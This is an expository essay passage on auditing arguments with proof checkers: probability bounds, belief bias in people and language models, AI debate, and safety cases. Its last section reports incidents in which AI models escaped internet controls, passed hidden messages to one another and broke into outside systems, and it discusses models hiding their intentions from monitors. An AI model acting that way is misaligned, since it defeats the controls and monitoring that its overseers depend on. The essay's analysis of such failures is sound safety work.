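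Only valid arguments give this guarantee. In another of Edgington's examples, Mary has a 90% chance of outscoring John in a test, and John has an 80% chance of outscoring Sue. Mary's chance of outscoring Sue must then be at least 70%. If the same numbers are instead their chances of winning tennis matches, nothing follows about Mary's match against Sue, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary.

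The guarantee shrinks quickly as the number of premises grows:

| Number of premises | Probability of each | Guaranteed probability of the conclusion | Probability that all premises are true, if they are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 36% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% | 82% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 37% |

The conclusion of a valid argument can be certainly false even when each of its twenty premises is 95% likely. In a fair lottery with twenty tickets and exactly one winner, "Ticket 1 will lose" is 95% likely, and so is the same claim about each of the other tickets. Together these claims entail that every ticket will lose, which contradicts the fact that one ticket wins.

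*On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) states a partial converse. If an argument needs every one of its premises, the uncertainty of its conclusion can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or 100% if the sum is higher. An auditor who wants a better figure has to know how the premises are related. Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption, which logic alone cannot supply. In philosophy, independence is often doubtful. For example, someone who suspects that Gödel's notion of a positive property makes no sense has a reason to doubt all his axioms about positive properties at once. If twenty premises at 95% are either all true or all false, the probability that they are all true is 95%, rather than the 36% it would be if they were independent.

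The theorem also limits how strongly one can believe contradictory premises. They entail a falsehood, which has an uncertainty of 100%, so their uncertainties must total at least 100%. One cannot consistently give 90% to each of the three contradictory premises in the toy argument about the universe, but one can consistently give 95% to each of twenty premises that cannot all be true. Edgington gives the example of an author who believes each statement in her book and is also sure that the book contains a mistake.

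An auditor can treat a possible mistranslation as one more uncertain premise. If each of ten premises is 99% likely and there is a 5% chance that the formalization is unfaithful, the conclusion as stated in English is at least 85% likely.

Such figures are rough at best, since few people could say whether they are 90% or 95% sure that necessary existence is positive. Edgington accepts that degrees of belief are usually not that precise, and warns against relying on results that depend on small numerical differences. Even without precise figures, a valid argument from a few nearly certain premises has a nearly certain conclusion, while one from many fairly likely premises may not.

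### What the bound leaves out

The theorem gives a minimum for the probability of the conclusion. The actual probability may be much higher, because a conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, and other evidence may support it. Deriving "Paris is in France" from twenty doubtful premises, for example, doesn't make that claim doubtful. If an argument's premises have a 36% chance of all being true, its conclusion is at least 36% likely, but the argument alone can't show how much more likely it is.

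Counting premises that a proof never uses makes the bound on the conclusion's uncertainty needlessly weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example has four premises, p, q, r and s, with uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. The conclusion is "p, and either q or r". Adding all four uncertainties gives a bound of 9/11, but the conclusion doesn't depend on s, and leaving s out lowers the bound to 5/11. The conclusion is false only if p is false, which has probability 1/11, or if q and r are both false, which has probability at most 2/11, so the bound falls further to 3/11.

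A dependency list helps with this, because an auditor has to add up the uncertainties of only the listed premises. A proof that used just p and q would give the bound of 3/11 at once. Its list would omit r, but r can still lower the bound. If q and r are independent, the probability that both are false is only 4/121, and the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 15/121, or about 12% instead of 27%. An auditor should therefore leave idle premises out of the sum but keep them in mind as possible extra support.

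Adams and Levine describe a case where spare premises make a large difference. In a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 say they are Democrats. Suppose each answer is 99% likely to be true. The conclusion "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on all 1,000 answers, whose uncertainties add up to far more than 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. "At least 600 are Democrats" is false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. The expected number of wrong answers among the 629 is 6.29, so the probability that 30 or more are wrong is at most 6.29/30, or 21%. The weaker conclusion is therefore at least 79% likely, even if the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance that it is false is less than one in a billion.

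Counting an argument's premises doesn't show how doubtful they are, because an author can join twenty premises with "and" and present them as one without changing the total doubt. The one-premise version of Anselm's argument, for example, has a premise that assumes there is an unsurpassed thing, so a sceptic should give that premise a low probability.

### Rejecting a premise because of the conclusion

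A reader can also use the inequality to reason from the conclusion back to the premises. If a reader is 99% sure that the conclusion is false, the uncertainties of the premises must total at least 99%. With three premises, at least one of them must have an uncertainty of 33% or more.

The English philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958) answered sceptics this way. If David Hume's principles were true, Moore argued, he could not know that the pencil in front of him existed. But he did know that it existed, so the principles were false. He accepted that the sceptic's argument was valid and used its validity against its premises. In Lean the reversal takes one line:

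```
example (P Q R C : Prop) (argument : P → Q → R → C) (notC : ¬ C) :
    ¬ (P ∧ Q ∧ R) := fun h => notC (argument h.1 h.2.1 h.2.2)
```

For any valid argument with three premises, the kernel accepts a proof that if the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. The proof doesn't identify which one, so the reader still has to decide which to reject.

A calculation suggests when the reversal is reasonable. Suppose a reader considers three premises and a conclusion separately, without noticing any connection between them, and gives each premise a 95% probability and the conclusion 1%. A proof then rules out the combination in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false, which had a probability of about 85% (0.95³ × 0.99). When she rescales the remaining possibilities to total 100%, the conclusion rises to about 7% and each premise falls to about 67%. If she had started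 with the conclusion at 50%, it would have risen to about 88%, and each premise would have fallen only to about 91%. Two readers who are equally confident in the premises can therefore respond differently to the same proof, with one accepting the conclusion and the other becoming much less sure of the premises.

Sobel reversed Gödel's argument, rejecting the axioms because they imply that every truth is necessary. Gödel may have welcomed that consequence, and the proof cannot show which of them was right. A shocking conclusion is a good reason for an auditor to look harder at the premises, but an auditor who reverses every argument with an unwelcome conclusion will never learn anything from such arguments.

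### How belief affects people's judgments

Moore disputed the premises and accepted the inference. People often get the inference itself wrong when they have a strong opinion about the conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias. The classic experiments are by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They asked students whether a conclusion followed from a short text, on the assumption that everything in the text was true. One argument was:

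- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Both premises would also be true if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes and some cheap cigarettes were not addictive. Exchanging "addictive things" and "cigarettes" in the premises makes the argument valid. The table shows how often the students accepted each kind of argument:

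| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. Evans and colleagues wondered whether people had misunderstood the task, so the instructions in the third experiment stressed twice that the answer should be "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. People still favored believable conclusions, answering correctly 97% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 43% of the time when they conflicted.

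In 2021, *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* reported the same pattern on a test of six arguments. 99% of answers were correct when logic and belief agreed, and 55% were correct when they conflicted.

Psychologists disagree about what causes belief bias. People might reason less carefully about conclusions they believe, or they might just be more willing to call the arguments for them valid. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. They found that believable conclusions made people more willing to accept arguments, but did not generally make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The effect did vary with people's reasoning ability. Earlier experiments by Trippas, Verde and Handley, reported in *Using forced choice to test belief bias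 in syllogistic reasoning*, support this finding. The bias disappeared when people saw two arguments together and had to choose the valid one.

In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues question the contrast between logic and belief. In ordinary life premises are uncertain, and under Adams's theorem a reader who doubts the conclusion may doubt the premises too. That is a defense of many everyday judgments, but not of the mistakes in the 1983 experiments, where participants were told to take the premises as true. It also doesn't explain why people accepted invalid arguments for conclusions they already believed.

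People working unaided rejected most invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but they accepted between 66% and 92% of those with believable ones. An auditor therefore most needs a proof checker when an argument supports something the auditor already believes.

### The same bias in language models

Many language models have the same bias, so an auditor may not avoid it by asking one to judge the argument. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 short arguments, some with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Twelve models did better when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points across the models, ranging from below 2 for the best to 46.9 for the worst. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity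 with Plausibility* (2025), other researchers have found similar effects with rules of inference outside the syllogism.

Having a theorem prover judge validity removes most of the bias, even when the model is small. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) used a four-billion-parameter model to translate each argument into logic, and Prover9 to decide whether it was valid. They compared this with letting the model decide. The "content effect" below measures how much accuracy depends on whether an argument is plausible and whether it is valid, and an unbiased system would ideally score 0.

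| Who decides whether the argument is valid | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prover9, from the model's translation | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| The model, from the English | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| The model, from its own translation | 79.2% | 20.2 |

Translating the argument into logic didn't help the model judge it, perhaps because the formulas still contained words such as "computer". The content effect that remained with Prover9 may be mostly chance. On the competition's 191 test arguments, the system had an accuracy of 95.3% and a content effect of 3.2. Kartáč and colleagues' formula predicts an effect of about 3.5 for an unbiased system with that accuracy on a test this small.

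Some errors came from the translation. In one, the model turned "not composed of computers" into a new property, "noncomputer", which had no logical connection with the "computer" in the premises, so the prover could not derive a conclusion that did follow. But ten of the 21 answers counted as errors on the practice set were correct, because the answer key had marked valid arguments as invalid. In the same competition, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the basic task by having a model help identify each argument's form, then looking up the form in a table of the 24 valid ones.

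These arguments have two or three short sentences, and their forms are well known. The results are little evidence of how fairly a model would judge the premises of a long argument in metaphysics, for which there is no table of answers.

### Students working with a formal checker

A machine's verdict might also mislead people who trust it too readily. The study of *LeanSide*, the system that translates students' proofs into Lean, included sessions in which 23 linear algebra students wrote 137 proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. None of them knew enough Lean to write a proof in it. For each step, the system showed an English version of its Lean translation and marked the step green if Lean had verified it. The students had to say whether the translation expressed what they meant and whether the verdict was right.

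Students agreed with experts about 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. They also recognized 99% of the system's wrong verdicts, often because they were sure of a step the system had failed to verify. But on three occasions students overlooked an unfaithful translation and then made no progress. This usually happened when the system had proved the mistranslated claim and marked it green, because they looked first at the steps with error messages.

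Labeling a whole proof "verified" did not immediately make doubtful students more confident. Their confidence rose once they had checked that each step expressed what they meant, which is what an auditor would want. Of the 23 students, 20 said it was useful to know that the Lean code existed but that they didn't need anything in it. The explanatory comments in the code helped the other three. One discovered that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero, and another that the prover had used the final conclusion to prove an intermediate step.

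The students knew what the proofs meant because they had written them, and most studied computer science. The study therefore shows that people without training in Lean can check translations of their own short arguments. An auditor of AI arguments has a harder task, because they have to work out what somebody else meant, perhaps for hundreds of steps.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Some arguments have a flaw that even a capable and unbiased critic cannot find. This is a problem for AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having two of them argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In the recursive version, debater A divides a hard question into easier ones and answers each. Debater B chooses one answer to dispute, and they repeat this until a question is easy enough for the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that A can choose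 the easier questions so that only one answer is wrong and neither debater can feasibly work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The standard example, from Barnes (2020), is testing whether a number is prime. Suppose N is the product of two enormous primes, and A claims that N itself is prime. If N were not prime, it would have a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than √N, so A splits the possible divisors into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. B can quickly show that N is not prime, using a test that doesn't require finding a divisor. But finding the false claim, and then repeating the search within that range, would amount to factoring N, which is infeasible if N is large enough, so B can only guess which claim is false.

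This case has the same structure as the lottery. B knows that one of the thousand claims is false, so each has a probability of 99.9%. Their uncertainties add up to 100%, so by Adams's theorem the argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion any probability above zero, however plausible each claim looks.

Formal checking solves the problem for the steps of a proof. If A has to prove each of the thousand claims in Lean, the kernel will reject any attempt to prove the false one, and B doesn't need to know where it is. For the same reason, nobody had to search the hundreds of thousands of lines in the VP ≠ VNP proofs for a mistake in the reasoning.

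But A can list the thousand claims as premises instead. The kernel will then accept the argument, because N would be prime if they were all true. The dependency list will show the thousand premises but not which one is false. A mathematician can reject these premises and insist on proofs. Arguments in philosophy and about the world, however, always need some unproved premises, and an AI system could spread one false assumption across so many of them that each looks harmless.

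In prover-estimator debate, A, the prover, still divides the question into smaller ones, but B, the estimator, gives a probability for each answer instead of naming a false one. A then has to challenge one of those probabilities. In the example, B can give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9% and still say that N is not prime. To win, A would have to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, but A doesn't know where the divisor is either. If A obfuscates again in the next round, B's probability will be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of smaller questions, so the errors on all q questions total at most 1/q.

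An honest B can therefore win without solving a problem that is too hard for both debaters. The guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities don't affect its outcome. A chain of a thousand claims that must all be true isn't stable, so A would have to find an argument with some redundancy, like the one about 600 Democrats.

The method also needs a judge who can settle the smallest questions. A judge can easily check whether a range contains a divisor if the range is small enough. Nobody has an equally simple way to check whether necessary existence is a positive property, so dividing Gödel's argument into smaller questions would still leave the judge with the question philosophers dispute.

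## Safety cases: arguments whose premises are about the world

Engineers arguing that a machine is safe have an advantage over philosophers arguing about positive properties, because they can collect evidence for most of their premises. They present their argument in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

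John Rushby, who devised the tests for begging the question, also works on safety cases. *Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) examines how a program might check their arguments.

### Logic doubt and epistemic doubt

The safety case for any interesting system is large, and reviewers may miss its faults. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, cites the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, as evidence that this worry is justified. He divides doubts about a safety case into two kinds. *Logic doubt* is doubt about whether the conclusion follows from what the engineers know. *Epistemic doubt* is doubt about their knowledge of the system's requirements, design, surroundings and hazards. Rushby proposes using proof tools to remove most of the logic doubt, so that reviewers can spend their time on the epistemic doubt.

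He uses his own PVS proof that God exists to illustrate what would remain. Most readers who learn that the proof is formally correct will closely examine its premises and how he formalized the conclusion. A safety case has to justify both, whereas a formal proof takes them as given.

Where a claim depends on judgment, Rushby lets engineers use a proof rule that amounts to "because an expert says so" instead of reducing the claim to axioms. The expert's reasons are attached as a comment. A reviewer can remove an assumption and see whether the proof fails. Rushby also wants engineers to break large judgments into smaller ones and to claim no more than the argument needs. For example, a simulation of a car's brakes calculates the car's exact deceleration, but the safety case may need only a maximum stopping distance, which is easier to check.

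In later slides, Rushby (2017) separates two kinds of step. A *reasoning step* derives a claim from subclaims, all of which must be true. An *evidential step* supports a subclaim with evidence, which people have to weigh. If a step mixes subclaims with evidence, the safety case's author can add subclaims until each step is of one kind.

### A robot in a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines along its corridors. Its engineers count the robot as safe enough if the risk from each of its hazards is acceptable, and they have identified three hazards:

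- Top claim: the robot is safe enough for the corridors.
- Subclaim 1: the risk that it hits somebody is acceptable.
- Subclaim 2: the risk that its battery catches fire is acceptable.
- Subclaim 3: the risk that it blocks an escape route is acceptable.

The top claim does not follow, because the robot may have a fourth hazard. The engineers can make the step valid by adding a side condition, that the robot has no other hazards in these corridors:

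```
example (Hazard : Type) (Acceptable : Hazard → Prop)
    (collision fire blockage : Hazard)
    (sub1 : Acceptable collision)
    (sub2 : Acceptable fire)
    (sub3 : Acceptable blockage)
    (side : ∀ h, h = collision ∨ h = fire ∨ h = blockage) :
    ∀ h, Acceptable h := by
  intro h
  rcases side h with e | e | e
  · rw [e]; exact sub1
  · rw [e]; exact sub2
  · rw [e]; exact sub3
```

Suppose a nurse points out that the wheels could carry infection between wards. The side condition is then false. The engineers can add `h = infection` to its list, but the proof fails until they also supply a subclaim that the risk of infection is acceptable. The failed proof shows them what they have to establish about infection, but the kernel could not have identified infection as a hazard. Rushby suspects that justifying the completeness of such a list will be much harder than justifying the claims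 already on it.

The side condition may also account for most of the uncertainty. If each of the three subclaims is 99% likely and the side condition is 90% likely, Adams's theorem guarantees only that the top claim is at least 87% likely.

Evidence works differently, because a second item can raise confidence in a claim. Suppose the engineers are 80% sure that the robot stops in time for people. A robot that stops in time always passes a certain test, and a robot that doesn't still passes it 10% of the time. After one pass, the engineers should be about 98% sure. Passing a second, independent test with the same error rate would raise their confidence to 99.8%. Repeating the first test with the same dummy in the same corridor might add almost nothing, so somebody who knows the tests has to judge how independent they are.

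Someone also has to judge whether the engineers' definition of "safe enough" matches the ordinary meaning. Several acceptable risks may add up to an unacceptable one, and then the formal conclusion is true but the robot is not safe enough in that ordinary sense.

### Assurance 2.0 and its treatment of doubts

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and Rushby developed this approach into a method for writing safety cases. Every reasoning step should eventually be deductive, so that the subclaims and side conditions together entail the claim. They accept that early drafts will fall short of this. If the hospital's engineers have not yet searched for other hazards, a tool could add a side claim that amounts to "something missing here". The step then counts as valid, but no evidence supports the added claim. The same trick can make any argument valid, but here reviewers can see from the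 label that the case is unfinished.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt or objection a *defeater*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A video of the robot hitting a visitor would rebut Subclaim 1. Evidence that the engineers tested the robot only with adult-sized dummies would undercut the subclaim but not rebut it, since the robot might still stop for children.

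A defeater can also arise from how two parts of a case interact. Suppose the robot avoids collisions by stopping whenever somebody is near. During an evacuation, a crowd could then keep it standing in a doorway. Stopping near people supports Subclaim 1 but is a reason to doubt Subclaim 3, particularly if the engineers tested the escape routes when the corridors were empty. The Lean proof doesn't reveal this problem because it treats the two subclaims as unrelated premises.

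According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to AI, a case is incomplete until its authors have refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The order in which they investigate defeaters can greatly affect how much work they have to do. It makes sense to start with a doubt that is easy to investigate and would be fatal to the case if confirmed, because the developer might then have to change the system or take it offline.

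A kernel never withdraws a theorem in response to an objection, so *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. As with the debate language Lara, the result depends on which objections people have entered.

### The faults that reviewers found

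The best-known count of faults in real safety cases comes from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues. For the study, two reviewers read three safety cases. One supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, another concerned the safety of European airspace as a whole, and the third was meant to show that a Swiss clay formation could safely hold radioactive waste for ten million years.

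The reviewers found 29 faults in the first case, 14 in the second and 2 in the third. The table lists them by kind. The last column is an estimate of what would have happened if the authors had written the arguments in a proof assistant and made every step deductive.

| Fault | Number | Likely effect of a formal check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that do not support the claim | 16 | The step fails until the author adds a connecting premise |
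| Ambiguous or misleading language | 10 | None, if one symbol covers both meanings |
| Missing evidence | 5 | The claim appears as a premise, with no sign that evidence is missing |
| Irrelevant premises | 5 | The dependency list omits them |
| Generalizing from too few cases | 4 | The step fails until the author adds the generalization |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The step fails until the author adds a connecting premise |
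| Assuming that the whole is safe because its parts are | 2 | The step fails until the author adds a premise about the whole |

Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher now at NASA, points out that none of the seven kinds is strictly a formal fallacy, an error visible from an argument's form alone. By the estimate in the table, a checker would have stopped the authors at 25 of the 45 faults and made them write down their assumptions, rather than simply catching the faults.

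The safety case for European airspace shows how this could help. It infers that the whole airspace is safe because each region is, but omits handovers of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions. A proof assistant would have required a further premise, and an obvious one is "handovers between regions are safe". A careless author could instead write "if each region is safe, the airspace is safe", and the kernel would accept that too. Even so, a reviewer may find the mistake more easily when it is stated in its own sentence.

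The count also suggests that people review such arguments unreliably. By the published figures, both reviewers marked the same instance for only 8 of the 45 faults. Part of the difference arose because one reviewer stopped marking a repeated fault after the first few times. But in the first safety case, each reviewer found two examples of misleading language, and all four passages were different.

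The sample is small, and two of the three cases were preliminary. The reviewers were not experts on air traffic or nuclear waste, and for the two airspace cases they read only the diagrams. So they may have missed false premises that a specialist would have noticed, such as a wrong estimate of how water moves through clay.

### Graydon's objection

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) surveyed twenty papers that proposed or discussed formalizing safety arguments and similar ones. None offered substantial evidence that formalization improves the arguments, or even that it addresses a real problem. Graydon credits only Rushby with acknowledging that the benefit is a hypothesis. Rushby's 2013 paper ends by suggesting that researchers "try this out and see if it works".

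Graydon accepts that a checker can verify deductive steps, but doubts that this is worthwhile. Managers, mechanical engineers and operators also have to understand a safety case, and many of them cannot read formal logic. If they misunderstand the argument and make a dangerous change to the system, formalization could do more harm than good. Rushby thinks that experimenting with a proof on a computer would communicate an argument better than reading it on a printed page, but that is also a hypothesis.

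Making a step deductive may also just move the doubt from the inference to a premise. Engineers usually argue that because they searched adequately for hazards and dealt with all those they found, they have dealt with all the hazards. This inference is reasonable but not valid. Changing the first premise to "we have found all the hazards" makes it valid, but the new premise is as uncertain as the old inference was. Rushby could agree and say that this is the purpose, because a reviewer then knows what to ask about. An experiment could measure whether reviewers actually do better this way.

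Graydon also argues that people cannot safely review the premises alone, which is a more serious problem for the division of labour between kernel and auditor. His example is a claim about a program's running time, which was measured on the false assumption that nothing interrupts the program. The figure may be good enough for one part of a safety case and dangerous in another, so a reviewer has to see how the argument uses it. An author could reduce this problem by writing the condition into the premise, as in "if nothing interrupts the program, it finishes in time". The proof would then fail wherever interruptions are possible, but this only works if somebody already knows about the condition.

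Graydon proposed several experiments to settle the matter. In one, some volunteers would look for every kind of fallacy in a safety argument, and others would look only for those a program cannot detect. The experimenters would record how long the volunteers took and any formal fallacies they missed. In another, people from different professions would read formal and informal versions of the same argument, and the experimenters would compare their reading speed and comprehension.

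He wrote that nobody knew how well reviewers spot formal fallacies in safety arguments. Belief bias may make them miss many, because engineers usually believe that their own system is safe. Specialists may do better, though, than the students in the belief-bias experiments. The *LeanSide* sessions with linear algebra students slightly ease the worry about readers.

In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues sought to automate part of the review of safety cases, because manual review requires expensive expertise. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) developed assurance cases, a broader class that includes safety cases, in a machine-checked logic, though they acknowledge that these documents are mainly for human readers. A working tool shows that engineers can formalize a safety case, but establishing whether doing so is worthwhile requires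 a comparison with ordinary review. Graydon's main question therefore still seems open.

### Safety cases at AI developers

AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases, though that question is unsettled. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

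Recent incidents showed how such an argument can fail. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during a security test. They used an internal service for software packages to leave messages for one another and to get online, and they broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 September, an agent in training used the system that looks up internet addresses to get out and send questions to an outside chatbot.

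A safety case for the claim "these models cannot reach the internet" would have the same structure as the hospital example. Each subclaim would state that engineers had closed a particular route, and a side condition would state that there were no other routes. In both incidents that side condition was false. A kernel would have accepted the argument, and a reviewer would have needed to know about the package service or the address system to object.

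OpenAI set out its revised approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A model moves from research to use by staff to release. Before each move, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from the training environment. This is in effect a continuing search for defeaters of the side condition. Greenwell and colleagues note that it is a fallacy to infer that no other hazards exist merely because nobody has evidence of any, but that finding none after a sufficiently exhaustive search is legitimate evidence that there are none.

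OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection: training models to behave as intended, restricting what they can access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If one fails, the others should prevent or limit the harm. How much this helps depends on whether they fail independently. Four independent layers that each fail in one attempt out of ten would all fail together once in 10,000 attempts, but layers with a shared weakness could all fail once in ten. Training and monitoring may share a weakness. OpenAI says that a model is easier to monitor if it writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning, so a model that had learned to hide such intentions would be both badly aligned and harder to monitor. A safety case that multiplied the four failure rates would have to include independence as a side condition and support it with separate evidence.

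Outsiders are starting to examine some of these premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models from the inside. Two days later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. Assessors who cannot see the records of a monitoring system's failures must rely on the company's claim that it works.
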